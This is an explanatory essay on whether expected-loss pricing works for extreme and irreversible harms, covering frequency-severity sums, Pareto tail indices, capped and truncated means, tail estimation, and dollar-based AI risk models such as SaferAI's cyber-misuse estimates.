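# Whether expected-loss pricing works for extreme and irreversible AI harms

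## How an expected loss is calculated and when the average exists

Expected-loss pricing expresses the size of a risk in money. An analyst estimates how often a harm occurs and how much it costs when it does, then multiplies the two. The result, the expected loss, is the probability-weighted average of all possible losses, usually per year. The method works well for car crashes and house fires, which are frequent, limited in size and mostly repairable. In the case of climate change, economists have argued over whether one money figure can also represent a risk whose worst case is enormous or permanent. The same question now arises for advanced AI, where the feared outcomes range from a software failure that hits thousands of businesses at once to engineered pandemics and the loss of human control over AI systems.

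### Frequency, severity and their sum

Actuaries, who calculate risks for insurers, split the problem in two. Frequency is the number of loss events in a period, and severity is the size of the loss in a single event. Nobody knows either in advance, so a frequency-severity model treats both as random. Write N for the number of events in a year and X₁, X₂ and so on for what each one costs. The year's total is then a compound sum, a random number of random amounts:

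S = X₁ + X₂ + … + X_N

Loss Data Analytics' *Aggregate Loss Guided Tutorials*, a set of exercises for actuarial students, give the average of this sum, where E stands for "the average of":

E(S) = E(N) × E(X)

If exactly n events happen, the average total loss is n × E(X). Averaging over every possible n replaces n with E(N), so the expected total loss is E(N) × E(X).

The expected loss describes what an insurer pays per period on average over many periods, but it is a poor guide to any single period. In one of the exercises, an insurer receives no claims in a period with probability 0.7, two claims with probability 0.2 and three with probability 0.1. Each claim costs 10 with probability 0.2 and otherwise nothing. The average number of claims is 0.7 and the average cost of a claim is 2, so the expected loss is 1.4. However, about 88% of periods cost nothing and the rest cost 10 or more.

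The formula also assumes that the number of events is independent of their size. A wave of cyberattacks that brings both more intrusions and worse ones would violate this assumption. Correlation between the losses themselves is less of a problem for the average, because the expected total is the sum of the individual expected losses whether or not those losses are related. But it makes the total vary much more around that average. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a plan for insuring AI systems that act with little human oversight, reports that three companies supply the underlying models for over 80% of deployments, so a defect in one model could affect many policyholders at once.

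### What the figure is for

A single number makes different kinds of risk comparable. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) start from an international safety standard's definition of risk, which combines the probability of a harm with its severity, and describe risk estimates as an aid to trading off risks, costs and benefits. They also cite an older, fuller description of risk that separates what can happen, how likely it is, and what would follow. An expected loss combines all three into one figure, so a one-in-ten chance of losing $1 million and a one-in-a-million chance of losing $100 billion both come to $100,000.

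Insurers start their premiums from the expected loss. Trout and colleagues would estimate how often and how badly an AI system fails, scale the result by how much the customer uses it, and then adjust for safeguards, the industry, and the chance that many customers suffer losses from one cause. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) calculates an insurer's total expected annual claims as the number of customers times the expected annual claim of each.

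Governments can also use expected losses when setting taxes and regulations. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) applies the compound sum to catastrophic AI harm, as several other AI risk models now do in dollars. It cites economic theory in which the best tax or regulation for a transformative technology depends on how much damage the technology might do, and raises the question of how to estimate that damage beforehand. Regulators also need such an estimate to weigh the costs and benefits of a proposed rule. If a type of accident has an expected loss of $30 million a year, a rule that halves its frequency is worth up to $15 million a year, which a regulator can compare with the cost of compliance.

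All of these uses require a finite average. If the expected loss is infinite, it stays infinite whether a rule cuts the frequency of accidents by half or by 1%, so it can't be used to rank the two rules. No premium would be high enough to cover the expected loss either.

### Thin tails, fat tails and the Pareto distribution

Whether the average is finite depends on the tail of the loss distribution, the part that covers the largest losses. A tail is thin if the probability of a loss falls exponentially or faster as the loss grows, and fat if it falls more slowly. *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy* (Pindyck, 2010) compares a thin-tailed and a fat-tailed distribution for global warming, both chosen so that warming of 4.5°C or more has a probability of about 10%. The probability of warming of 10°C or more is 0.67% with the thin tail and 4.1% with the fat tail. For 20°C or more,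 the fat-tailed probability is 1.7%, nearly 400 times the thin-tailed one, although the averages of the two distributions are only a degree apart (2°C and 3°C).

The economist Martin Weitzman, whose work on climate catastrophe provoked much of this debate, defined a tail as fat when its moment generating function is infinite (*On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, 2009). That function is the average of e^(tX), where X is the loss and t is a positive number. It gives large losses exponentially growing weight, and it is infinite when their probabilities fall too slowly to offset that weight.

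A fat tail does not by itself imply an infinite average. The lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the loss follows a bell curve, has a fat tail by Weitzman's definition, yet its mean and variance are both finite. Any distribution with a fixed maximum is thin-tailed by the same definition, whatever its shape below that maximum.

The standard fat tail is the power law, and the most widely used power law is the Pareto distribution. For losses of at least m, the probability that a loss exceeds x is

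P(X > x) = (m/x)^α

The exponent α is the tail index, and the smaller it is, the fatter the tail. At α = 2, losses ten times as large are a hundred times as rare. At α = 1 they are only ten times as rare. (Some authors use the inverse, ξ = 1/α, so that a larger number means a fatter tail, a habit that *Pareto models for risk management* (2019) calls confusing.) The mean loss is

E(X) = α·m/(α − 1), if α is greater than 1

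and at α = 1 or below it is infinite.

The average is finite only when α is above 1. Losses can be divided into layers, from m to 10m, from 10m to 100m, and so on without limit. Each layer is ten times as wide as the one below it, but fewer losses reach it. At α = 1.5, each layer adds about a third as much to the average as the layer below, so the total is finite. At α = 1, the greater width exactly offsets the drop in the number of losses, so every layer adds the same amount (about 2.3 times m) and the total is infinite. Below 1, the total is also infinite because each layer adds more than the last.

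The St. Petersburg paradox, an eighteenth-century puzzle, has the same structure. A player tosses a coin until it lands tails and receives 2ⁿ dollars if that takes n tosses. Each possible n contributes one dollar to the average, so the average payoff is infinite. Yet Chen and Wang (2024), in *Infinite-mean models in risk management*, observe that few people would pay more than $20 to play. If the casino can pay no more than 2⁴⁰ dollars, about $1.1 trillion, the average payoff drops to $41.

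### A worked example

Suppose a type of accident happens ten times a year on average and each one costs at least $1 million. The expected annual loss is ten times the Pareto mean. The table shows this total for several tail indices, with no limit on a single loss and with each loss capped at $1 trillion or $100 trillion. The capped figures use the single-parameter Pareto formula from *Limited Expected Values*, a reference table for actuaries.

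| Tail index α | No cap | Cap of $1 trillion per event | Cap of $100 trillion per event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $15 million | $15 million | $15 million |
| 1.5 | $30 million | $30 million | $30 million |
| 1.1 | $110 million | $85 million | $94 million |
| 1 | infinite | $148 million | $194 million |
| 0.8 | infinite | $752 million | $1.95 billion |

In the top two rows the cap makes no visible difference, so people who disagree about the worst case can still agree on a price. In the row for 1.1 the uncapped average exists, but almost a quarter of it comes from the part of losses above $1 trillion. In the row for 0.8 the cap determines the mean loss per event, which is about $75 million under the lower cap and $195 million under the higher one.

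We could learn little about the cap from experience. At α = 0.8, about one event in 63,000 reaches $1 trillion. With ten events a year, that is one such loss roughly every 6,300 years on average, yet the choice between the two caps changes the price by a factor of 2.6. Losses of that size are plausible. Trout and colleagues cite an estimate that the COVID-19 pandemic cost the United States about $20 trillion in 2026 dollars.

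The method of limiting the loss also affects the result. A $1 trillion cap counts a $5 trillion loss as $1 trillion, much as a policy limit does. Many actuaries truncate instead, which removes losses above the limit from the model. At α = 0.8, truncation gives a mean loss of about $59 million or $155 million, depending on the limit, compared with $75 million or $195 million under a cap. In *A Note on the Upper-Truncated Pareto Distribution*, a guide for insurers who have to choose the limit, Clark (2013) acknowledges that analysts may disagree about what losses are possible. In Clark's example, where losses are at least $1 million, raising the truncation point from $10 million to $1 billion increases the mean from $1.84 million to $2.05 million if the tail index is 1.95, but from $2.8 million to $13.9 million if it is 0.75.

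### Do real losses behave like this?

Researchers have found tail indices below 1 in data fairly often. Chen and Wang collect estimates of 0.6 to 0.7 for both nuclear accidents and cyber losses, and 0.6 to 1.5 for earthquakes. In one study of banks' operational losses, the estimates for six of eight business lines were below 1, though the difference was statistically significant for only two of the six. There is much less evidence for AI agents. Trout and colleagues see signs that the worst incidents are getting more expensive and think losses could become heavy-tailed if little effort goes into controlling extreme cases, but this is a forecast, not a measured index.

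One objection to infinite averages is that the world contains a finite amount of money and a finite number of people, so no real loss can have one. *On the shadow moments of apparently infinite-mean phenomena* (Taleb and Cirillo, 2015) makes this argument about war, which cannot kill more people than are alive, and notes that any loss with an upper bound has a finite mean. The paper argues that an analyst who finds a tail index below 1 in such data has mistaken a very distant limit for no limit. It proposes a smooth mathematical transformation that restores the limit and gives lower averages than plain truncation does.

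Chen and Wang accept that the financial world is finite but still use infinite-mean models. They argue that these models often fit the data better, and that bounding them afterward can give varying or even misleading results. *Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models* (2024), which uses such models throughout, concedes that no one can be certain a real dataset came from one.

In practice the disagreement is smaller than it sounds, because nobody in it expects an infinite loss. Taleb and Cirillo point out that data from well below the limit look almost the same with the limit as without it. An estimated tail index below 1 is therefore best read as a sign that the average loss, though finite, depends on the limit, which is not in the data.

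### Four difficulties that are easy to confuse

Discussions of catastrophe often conflate four problems with expected losses: the mean may be infinite, the harm may be hard to reverse, its probability may be impossible to know objectively, and economists may be unable to value the loss meaningfully. Weitzman mentions the last three in the opening paragraph of his paper on climate catastrophe, before he turns to fat tails. A risk can have any one of these problems without the others, and they need different remedies.

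An infinite mean loss is a property of the model, so an analyst can remove it by setting a defensible cap on losses or choosing a distribution with a finite mean. The analyst can then calculate an expected loss, but it is only as reliable as that choice. In a related result from economics, the expected loss of welfare is infinite even though nobody can lose more than they have. That result depends on how much an extra dollar is worth to people who have almost nothing.

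A mean can be finite and still be impossible to estimate, because the record is too short to include most of the events that affect it most. For wars, *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (2015) puts the true mean at almost three times the average of the recorded casualties when the count includes smaller conflicts. Uncertainty can also make the predicted mean infinite when the true mean is finite. *Estimation of Operational Risk Capital Charge under Parameter Uncertainty* (2009) notes that an analyst who is unsure of the tail index, and gives some probability to values of 1 or below, will predict an infinite average loss even if the true index is 3. Carpenter and colleagues describe a deeper version of the problem for advanced AI, where nobody has yet thought of some of the harms that belong in the calculation.

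Insurers already treat the evidence about a risk and the size of the possible loss as separate matters. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) includes assessable probability and severity among its conditions for an insurable risk, and lists a bounded maximum loss separately.

Some losses have no agreed price, even when the tail is thin and the probability is known precisely. Suppose a dam has a 2% chance of flooding the only valley where a certain plant grows. To calculate the expected loss, we have to multiply 0.02 by a dollar value for losing the plant, and better statistics on dams would not settle the disagreement over that value.

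An annual expected loss can overlook whether damage is permanent. Two accidents may each cost $1 billion, but one can be repaired within a year and the other never can. If the $1 billion figure reflects only the damage, the expected loss treats them the same, even though a permanent loss also takes away the chance to act on what people learn later. Pindyck treats irreversibility as a separate subject from fat tails, and notes that in climate policy it applies both to emissions and to the spending that reduces them. Greenhouse gases stay in the atmosphere for a very long time, and money spent on insulating homes or redesigning cars cannot be recovered. Weitzman (2009), in *Some Basic Economics of Extreme Climate Change*, worries more about the gases, because people learn slowly about changes they cannot undo and, by the time they are sure of a disaster, it may be too late to avoid it.

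## How AI risk models put dollar figures on harm

In December 2025 SaferAI, a group that researches AI risk management, published a method for estimating the expected loss from dangerous uses of AI, together with a first application to cybercrime. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describe the method, and Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, report the results for cybercrime. The method is a frequency-severity model in which the frequency has three parts. For each type of attack, the researchers multiply four factors:

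expected annual damage = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × probability of success × damage per successful attack

If 100 criminal groups each attempt 50 attacks a year, 2% of the attacks succeed, and each success costs the victim $1 million, the expected damage is $100 million a year. Separating these factors shows how AI might raise the total. It could bring in new attackers, let existing ones work faster, help more attacks succeed, or make each success more costly.

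### From a type of attack to a sum of money

The method has six steps, and the first is to choose scenarios. The researchers listed types of attacker, target and technique, which could be combined into 560 scenarios. They kept the nine that were realistic, common in the past and likely to get worse with AI, ranging from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. They measured all harm in US dollars for simplicity, but noted that cyberattacks can also kill people.

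Next, the modelers break each attack into the steps it requires, using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalog of attackers' tactics such as getting into a network or moving between the computers inside it. An attack succeeds only if every step does, so the model multiplies the steps' probabilities, each conditional on the step before. Small improvements therefore compound. If an attack has five steps that each work 60% of the time, it succeeds about 8% of the time, but if AI raises each step to 70%, that rises to about 17%.

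The third step is to set a baseline by estimating every factor for a world in which attackers get no useful help from AI. The researchers draw these estimates from police, government and industry data, and a specialist reviews each model. To test the review, they secretly falsified three of the 12 probabilities they sent to one reviewer, who objected to all three.

The fourth step is to choose indicators of what an AI system can do. The cyber study uses two benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. Cybench has 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench has 40 real software vulnerabilities for which companies had offered rewards.

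No data connect a benchmark score to the number of ransomware attacks, so in the fifth step the researchers ask experts. A typical question is how likely a criminal group would be to complete a given stage of an attack if it had an AI system that could solve benchmark tasks up to a given difficulty. Each expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lies between them. The experts then discuss their answers and estimate again. One scenario, ransomware attacks on small businesses, had ten factors and five levels of AI capability, so each expert gave 50 answers per round. The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. For the other eight scenarios, they prompted the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer as five different security specialists.

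The last step combines the experts' answers by Monte Carlo simulation. A computer picks one expert at random, draws a value for every factor from the ranges that expert gave, and multiplies the values. After many repetitions, the results form a distribution of possible annual damage, whose mean is the expected loss.

### What the cyber models found

Murray and colleagues estimated a higher expected loss with the best AI of October 2025 than without AI in seven of the nine scenarios. That level of AI could complete 55% of the Cybench tasks and 12.5% of the BountyBench tasks. Amateur phishing showed the largest increase. The estimates rose again for a future AI able to do every task in both benchmarks. No single factor explained all the increases.

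The small-business scenario is the only one in which human and simulated experts answered the same questions. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, were up to 70% lower. Because the model multiplies its factors, these gaps compound, and the human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk was sometimes more than ten times the simulated one. The researchers acknowledge that their totals for the other eight scenarios may be systematically too low. The gap also widened as the assumed AI became more capable, so the simulated estimates may understate how fast risk grows with capability.

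The distribution of total risk from the human experts was very lopsided. Its mean, or expected value, was above the interquartile range (the middle half of the results), so more than three quarters of the simulated outcomes were lower than the mean. A few high estimates can produce this pattern. If eight experts put the annual damage at $1 billion and a ninth puts it at $100 billion, the mean is $12 billion, compared with $1 billion without the ninth expert.

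Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. They see the results as illustrations of what such a model can provide, but think comparisons within and between scenarios can already help defenders set priorities. That is a sensible reading, though even the comparisons depend on the shape chosen for the damage curve.

### A damage curve with a maximum

To run the simulation, the researchers have to turn each expert's few numbers into a complete curve. For quantities with no natural upper limit, including damage per attack, they use the PERT distribution, which comes from a 1962 paper on how long the activities in a project take. It has a minimum a, a most likely value m and a maximum b. Its mean is

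mean = (a + 4m + b) / 6

The expert's best guess is m, and the computer then calculates a and b so that the curve fits the expert's range. The maximum therefore comes from the fitting, and the expert may not believe that losses stop there. The curve gives any larger loss a probability of zero.

Murray and colleagues chose this family of curves partly because its limits exclude impossible values. That is a good reason for probabilities, which cannot exceed 1, but a weaker one for damage, because a cyberattack can, in rare cases, cost a thousand times the usual amount.

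In two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware against large companies, the expected loss fell when attackers gained access to AI. The simulated experts argued that the AI of the time would hinder skilled attackers. But they also tended to give narrower and more symmetric ranges than the baseline, which helps explain the drop because the mean of a PERT curve depends on the minimum and maximum as well as the best guess. If a range with a minimum of $1 million, a best guess of $4 million and a maximum of $13 million narrows to $2 million to $6 million with the same best guess, the mean falls from $5 million to $4 million, which lowers the expected loss by 20%.

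A fat tail has the opposite effect, which can be much larger. Suppose an expert's best guess is again $4 million per attack, with a 5% chance that the damage is below $1.9 million and a 5% chance that it is above $8.9 million. The PERT curve that fits these answers runs from $1 million to $13 million and has a mean of $5 million. Replacing only the top 5% of that curve, the part above $8.9 million, with a Pareto tail leaves the median and the 95th percentile unchanged. The table shows the mean damage per attack for several tail indices, with each loss capped at one of three amounts.

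| Top 5% of losses | Cap of $100 million | Cap of $10 billion | Cap of $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| PERT (maximum $13 million) | $5.0 million | $5.0 million | $5.0 million |
| Pareto, α = 3 | $5.2 million | $5.2 million | $5.2 million |
| Pareto, α = 1.5 | $5.6 million | $5.8 million | $5.8 million |
| Pareto, α = 1.1 | $5.9 million | $7.2 million | $8.0 million |
| Pareto, α = 0.7 | $6.5 million | $15.7 million | $52.0 million |

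The last row uses a tail index from the range that Chen and Wang report for cyber losses. How serious the PERT curve's error is depends on the scenario. A small business cannot lose much more than it is worth, so something like the first column applies, where the PERT mean is at most 23% too low. An attack on a power grid, or a program that spreads by itself from company to company, has no such limit. The PERT curve leaves out two thirds of the expected loss with a cap of $10 billion, and nine tenths with a cap of $1 trillion.

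The experts estimate the average damage of an attack, so the curve shows their uncertainty about that average, not how much damage varies between attacks. If they could work out the true average, including rare disasters, their estimates would already account for the tail. Murray and colleagues doubt that people can do this by intuition. They concede that damage per attack probably has a fat tail and that their method therefore likely underestimates the total risk. They recommend modeling the tail separately.

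A loss distribution with no maximum can still understate extreme losses. *Modeling Local Exploit Hazard* (2026), which models the risk that attackers will exploit software flaws in a particular organization, suggests drawing the loss per incident from a lognormal distribution, which has no upper limit, but warns that this still understates the extreme tail. A lognormal curve with the same 5th and 95th percentiles as the example has a mean of $4.6 million, slightly less than the PERT curve's.

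### Factors that rise together

The other main simplification in the four-factor product is that its factors do not affect one another. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, study what this assumption costs. They work at the US Federal Reserve, and their subject is AI agents, systems that take actions such as moving money or changing records. Banks calculate the expected loss on a loan as the probability of default, times the share of the loan they would lose, times the amount outstanding. By analogy, the expected harm from an agent is

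expected harm = probability of a harmful action × severity × blast radius

The blast radius is how much the action can reach, such as the number of accounts or records. If each step an agent takes has probability h of being harmful, the probability of at least one harmful action in T steps is 1 − (1 − h)^T. With h at 0.1%, that is 9.5% for 100 steps and 18% for 200, so an agent that runs twice as long without review is almost twice as likely to do harm. Severity is the size of the harm multiplied by 1 − ψ, where ψ is the chance that somebody notices the harm in time and can put it right.

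Nagaraj and Lee's main point is that one cause can raise the probability of harm, its severity and the number of accounts affected all at once. A hacker who takes control of an agent makes harmful actions more likely, hides them from the people who might reverse them, and gains access to more accounts. Suppose this happens in one session in ten. In an ordinary session, the probability of harm is 1%, the severity is $1,000 per account and the agent can reach 10 accounts. In a hacked session, the figures are 5%, $2,000 and 20. The true expected harm is $290 per session, but an analyst who averages each factor separately and multiplies the averages gets $169. In the paper's simulation, which uses illustrative numbers, the true expected loss is 2.1 times the product of the averages. The error is worse for the most extreme losses. Hackers are involved in 3% of all simulated sessions but in 98%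 of the worst 1%.

The SaferAI models include some of these connections. The probability of each step in an attack depends on the previous step, and each simulation run draws all its factors from one expert's estimates, so an expert who is pessimistic about everything produces some very high totals. But the models do not link the number of attackers to the chance of success, although easier attacks would presumably attract more people.

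A critic commenting on *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, the post in which SaferAI presented its models online, argued that the number of attacks would soar if they became very profitable, and that companies would spend more on defense if losses mounted. The models assume a fixed number of attempts per attacker, so they miss both effects, which push total losses in opposite directions. The SaferAI researchers agreed that the static nature of their models was probably the biggest drawback. They could describe these connections mathematically, but experts would have to guess another number for each one. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, a paper that grew out of a workshop with 22 experts, show how quickly the number of possible connections grows: five factors form ten pairs that might be correlated, and ten factors form 45. They report that most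 current models assume the factors are independent, an assumption they consider rarely justified.

An estimate made by multiplying uncertain factors is sensitive to errors in each of them. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) illustrates how to turn a benchmark score into a company's expected legal liability. It multiplies about 3.2 million queries a year by damages of about $32,000 per case, then by three small fractions for how common risky queries are, how often the model fails on them, and how often legal action follows. Together the fractions come to one in ten million, which gives an expected liability of about $10,000 a year. If any one of the fractions should be ten times higher, the expected liability rises to about $100,000 a year.

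### Keeping risk within a budget

Some of the newer proposals go beyond estimating an expected loss and use it to control an AI system. Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, design a program that monitors an AI system in operation and adjusts its data, hardware or model when the risk gets too high. They define risk as the expected loss, R = E(L), and require it to stay within a budget:

R ≤ B

This definition assumes that the expected loss, R, is finite. An infinite R would exceed every budget, however well the system behaved. Even a finite R may fall within or exceed the budget depending on the cap on losses. In the table above, a budget of $10 million per attack is enough in every case except the last two, where the tail index is 0.7 and a single loss can reach $10 billion or more. Two regulators could therefore agree on 95% of a system's loss distribution and still disagree about whether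 to shut it down.

CENTRY also does not observe losses directly, but infers hidden levels of risk from how the system behaves. Someone has to specify how harmful each outcome would be and how much risk is acceptable. Banerjee and Raju prove that, under stated assumptions, the system will keep to its budget, but the proof cannot show that the loss function includes the worst outcomes.

A budget for expected loss also treats a stream of small losses and a rare disaster as equal when their averages match. California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, instead defines catastrophic risk by the size of a single event, with thresholds of more than 50 deaths or more than $1 billion in damage. To apply such a threshold, a regulator needs the probability that a loss will exceed it. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that decision-makers may prefer this probability to an expected loss. Their simulations can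 in principle supply it, but a damage curve with a maximum would understate the probability of an extreme event.

GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* estimates both expected annual damage and the probability of an extreme loss. Its researchers asked experts what would happen if AI systems that can help build self-spreading malware became widely available. In that scenario, the median estimate of expected damage rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars a year. The median probability of at least one attack in 2026 costing $10 billion or more roughly tripled. GovAI cautions that the sample was small and the evidence fragmentary.

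*R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, adds a stress test. An organization estimates how large the loss would be in a severe but plausible scenario, such as the failure of a component that many systems share, and judges whether it could withstand that loss. It must list its assumptions but does not need to estimate a probability. The test is required even when the expected loss is low. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) moves further away from a single dollar figure. Its 272 experts assigned probabilities to levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic, in ten areas of harm. Two of these areas, privacy and democratic norms, have no market price.

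The probability of a harm depends on how an analyst defines the event, as *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) points out. If one chatbot conversation in ten million leads to serious harm, a chatbot that has ten million conversations a year has a 63% chance of causing serious harm at least once that year. An annual expected loss avoids this ambiguity because it counts all the conversations. A rating that combines severity with the probability per conversation would make the same product look almost harmless.

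### The case for putting numbers on AI risk

Defenders of quantification do not claim that the first numbers will be accurate. Their best precedent is nuclear power, which SaferAI describes in *Quantitative AI risk assessment*. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the first systematic study of the probability of reactor accidents. Critics attacked it, and in 1979 the commission rejected part of the findings. But the study had shown that seemingly minor events contributed more to the risk than the catastrophic failures regulators had focused on, and the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island began with such events. The study also made engineers write down assumptions that others could dispute. Nuclear safety regulation is now based on probabilistic assessment, with a benchmark of less than one damaged reactor core in 10,000 years of operation.

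The comparison is limited because engineers can list most of the ways a reactor's parts might fail, whereas Jackson and colleagues emphasize that general-purpose AI systems work in open-ended settings and can fail in ways nobody has listed. But the current alternative also has problems. AI companies mostly set thresholds in words, such as whether a model gives novices "meaningful" help in making a biological weapon. People can read these words differently, and a company can reinterpret them when they become inconvenient. Such thresholds also describe what the model can do rather than the harm that would follow, so companies cannot use them to judge whether a safeguard has reduced the harm enough.

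Numerical estimates also show where experts disagree. The nine human experts in the cyber study differed far more about quantities than about probabilities, and their estimates of quantities spread further apart as the assumed AI became more capable. A verbal rating of "high risk" would have hidden this. Because the main disagreement was about quantities, research on how many people would take up cybercrime and what a successful attack costs would narrow the range more than further work on the individual steps of an attack. Touzet and colleagues, also at SaferAI, add that analysts can attach a confidence level to a number and break it down to see where a safeguard would do the most good. They also warn that people give too much weight to figures that look precise. In the five industries they studied, including aviation and finance, regulators combine probabilistic estimates with firm guarantees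 against events they consider unacceptable.

The critic of SaferAI's post accepted the value of written reasoning but doubted that multiplying many small estimates gives a better total. The critic suggested that it might be more accurate to describe the AI system to experts and ask them directly how much damage it would do. If experts agree on each narrow question but not on the total, the critic argued, they must disagree with the model that connects the two, and using the model hides their disagreement. SaferAI replied that experts find narrow questions easier, and that people who answer a broad question may be imagining quite different scenarios. The researchers also cited older studies in which breaking a question into parts led to better estimates. They conceded that errors in combining the parts might cancel the gain, and said they would like to try both approaches and compare them.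 The critic's objection is strongest for the total in dollars, which depends most on how the model combines its parts. The detailed model has a clear advantage for deciding which safeguard to improve first.

The strongest argument for numerical predictions is that events can refute them. If a model predicts that damage will rise tenfold and yearly damage does not change, something in the model is wrong. One of SaferAI's models predicts that once AI can solve all of BountyBench, each criminal group will carry out substantially more attacks that both steal and encrypt a victim's data. Murray and colleagues expect the effect to be large enough for security firms to notice. They also hope to publish predictions before controlled experiments comparing people working with and without AI.

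Nearly a year later, Jackson and colleagues still listed validation among the field's open problems. Sources differ widely on how much damage past attacks did, which makes it hard to test a model against history. As criminals adopt AI for routine work, fewer attacks without AI will be left to serve as a baseline, and experiments with volunteers may become the only way to measure what AI adds. Even with good records, a few years of data could test a model's estimate of how often ransomware groups attack, but not its estimate of how likely a single attack is to cost $10 billion.

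## What limited data can show about extreme losses

When accident costs have a fat tail, the average cost of past accidents is usually lower than the true mean. Suppose the accidents in the first worked example, which happen ten times a year and cost at least $1 million each, have a tail index of 1.1. The true mean is then $11 million per accident. Ten years of records contain about 100 accidents, and about nine in ten such records include no loss above $534 million, the level that one accident in a thousand exceeds. The average loss in those records is about $5.1 million, less than half the true mean.

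### How much of the mean comes from rare events

For a Pareto distribution, we can calculate how much of the mean comes from events that a short record is likely to miss. Losses above x contribute α·m^α·x^(1−α)/(α − 1) to the mean. Dividing this by the whole mean, α·m/(α − 1), leaves (m/x)^(α−1). A loss exceeds x with probability p = (m/x)^α, so we can replace m/x with p^(1/α):

share of the mean from events rarer than p = p^((α−1)/α), if α is greater than 1

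| Tail index α | Rarer than 1 in 100 | Rarer than 1 in 10,000 | Rarer than 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5% | 0.2% | 0.01% |
| 1.5 | 22% | 5% | 1% |
| 1.1 | 66% | 43% | 28% |

At α = 1.5, an analyst who never sees a one-in-a-million accident misses only 1% of the mean loss. At α = 1.1, the analyst misses 28%. With ten accidents a year, an accident that rare happens about once in 100,000 years.

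The historical average is an unbiased estimate of the expected loss. Cirillo and Taleb (2016), in *Expected shortfall estimation for apparently infinite-mean models of operational risk*, drew 1,000 losses from a power law with a tail index of 0.8 and a maximum of 100 million. The true mean was 5,940, but the sample averaged 3,516. When they repeated the exercise 1,000 times, the mean of the sample averages was 5,882, close to the true mean, because a few samples with enormous losses made up for the many whose averages were too low. But an insurer or a regulator has only one history, and its average is probably too low. *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables* (2020) concludes that when a tail is as fat as that of pandemics, forecasters should predict something other than the mean.

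### Estimating a tail index

If losses follow a power law, an analyst can partly correct for the missing events. The moderately large losses show how quickly the probability falls as losses grow, and extending that rate gives the probability of losses nobody has seen. The usual tool is the Hill estimator. It takes the k largest losses, from X₁ (the largest) down to X_k, and treats the last as a threshold:

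estimated α = k / [ln(X₁/X_k) + ln(X₂/X_k) + … + ln(X_k/X_k)]

In a Pareto tail, the natural logarithm of the ratio of a loss to the threshold averages 1/α, so an analyst can estimate α by calculating that average from recorded losses and taking its reciprocal. The mean loss is finite only if α is above 1. Suppose the four largest losses on record are $100 million, $30 million, $12 million and $10 million. If the analyst uses all four, with the smallest as the threshold and included in the average, the estimate of α is 1.12, which implies a finite mean. If the analyst uses only the top three in the same way, the estimate is 0.99, which implies an infinite mean. If the largest loss had been $1 billion instead of $100 million, the estimate from all four would be 0.68.

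The standard error of an estimated tail index α is about α divided by the square root of k, the number of losses above the threshold, so it shrinks slowly as losses accumulate. To distinguish a tail index of 1.1 from 1 with 95% confidence, an analyst needs about 465 losses above the threshold. If the tail is the top 5% of losses, the full record must contain more than 9,000 losses.

Even a long record doesn't determine which threshold to use. A low threshold supplies more data but includes ordinary losses that may not follow the power law, while a high one leaves too few losses to average out chance. Chen and Wang suggest using roughly the top 1% to 5% and plotting the estimate for many thresholds to see whether it levels off. The estimate levels off at about 0.85 for the cost of fighting wildfires in Alberta, but it never does in a textbook example using AT&T's share price.

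A second method fits a curve, the generalized Pareto distribution, to the amounts by which losses exceed a threshold u:

P(X − u > y) = (1 + ξy/β)^(−1/ξ)

Here β sets the scale and ξ is 1/α, so a ξ of 1 or more implies an infinite mean. A theorem from the 1970s justifies this choice by showing that, for most common distributions, losses above a high enough threshold come close to this shape, whatever the rest of the distribution looks like. The theorem does not specify how high the threshold must be. One popular check is to plot the average excess over each threshold and look for a straight line, but Chen and Wang point out that this fails when the mean is infinite, because there is then no finite average excess to estimate.

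### Evidence from banks, cyberattacks and epidemics

The largest of these datasets comes from banking. In 2002, 89 banks gave the Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, more than 47,000 records of operational losses, the kind caused by fraud, lawsuits or failed systems. In *The Modelling of Operational Risk*, Moscadelli (2004) fitted generalized Pareto curves to the losses in eight lines of business. As mentioned earlier, six of the eight tail indices were below 1, and all eight were between 0.7 and 1.2. Chen and Wang count two of the six as statistically significant, while Cirillo and Taleb count three: corporate finance, trading and sales, and payment and settlement. For asset management, the estimate was 1.18, from the 107 largest of 1,109 losses. The usual error approximation gives a 95% interval of about 0.8 to 2.0, which includes values below 1, so even there the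 data do not rule out an infinite mean.

One such line makes the whole bank's expected loss infinite, because the fattest tail dominates the sum. In *Infinite Mean Models and the LDA for Operational Risk*, Neslehová, Embrechts and Chavez-Demoulin (2006) studied how this affects the frequency-severity models that banks use to decide how much capital to set aside. A single loss can exceed everything the bank holds in reserve, which they named the "one loss causes ruin problem."

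For cyber losses, the evidence is thinner than the often-quoted range of 0.6 to 0.7 suggests. Chen and Wang take the range from two earlier papers and give no sample size or margin of error, so we can't tell how firmly the data rule out a value above 1.

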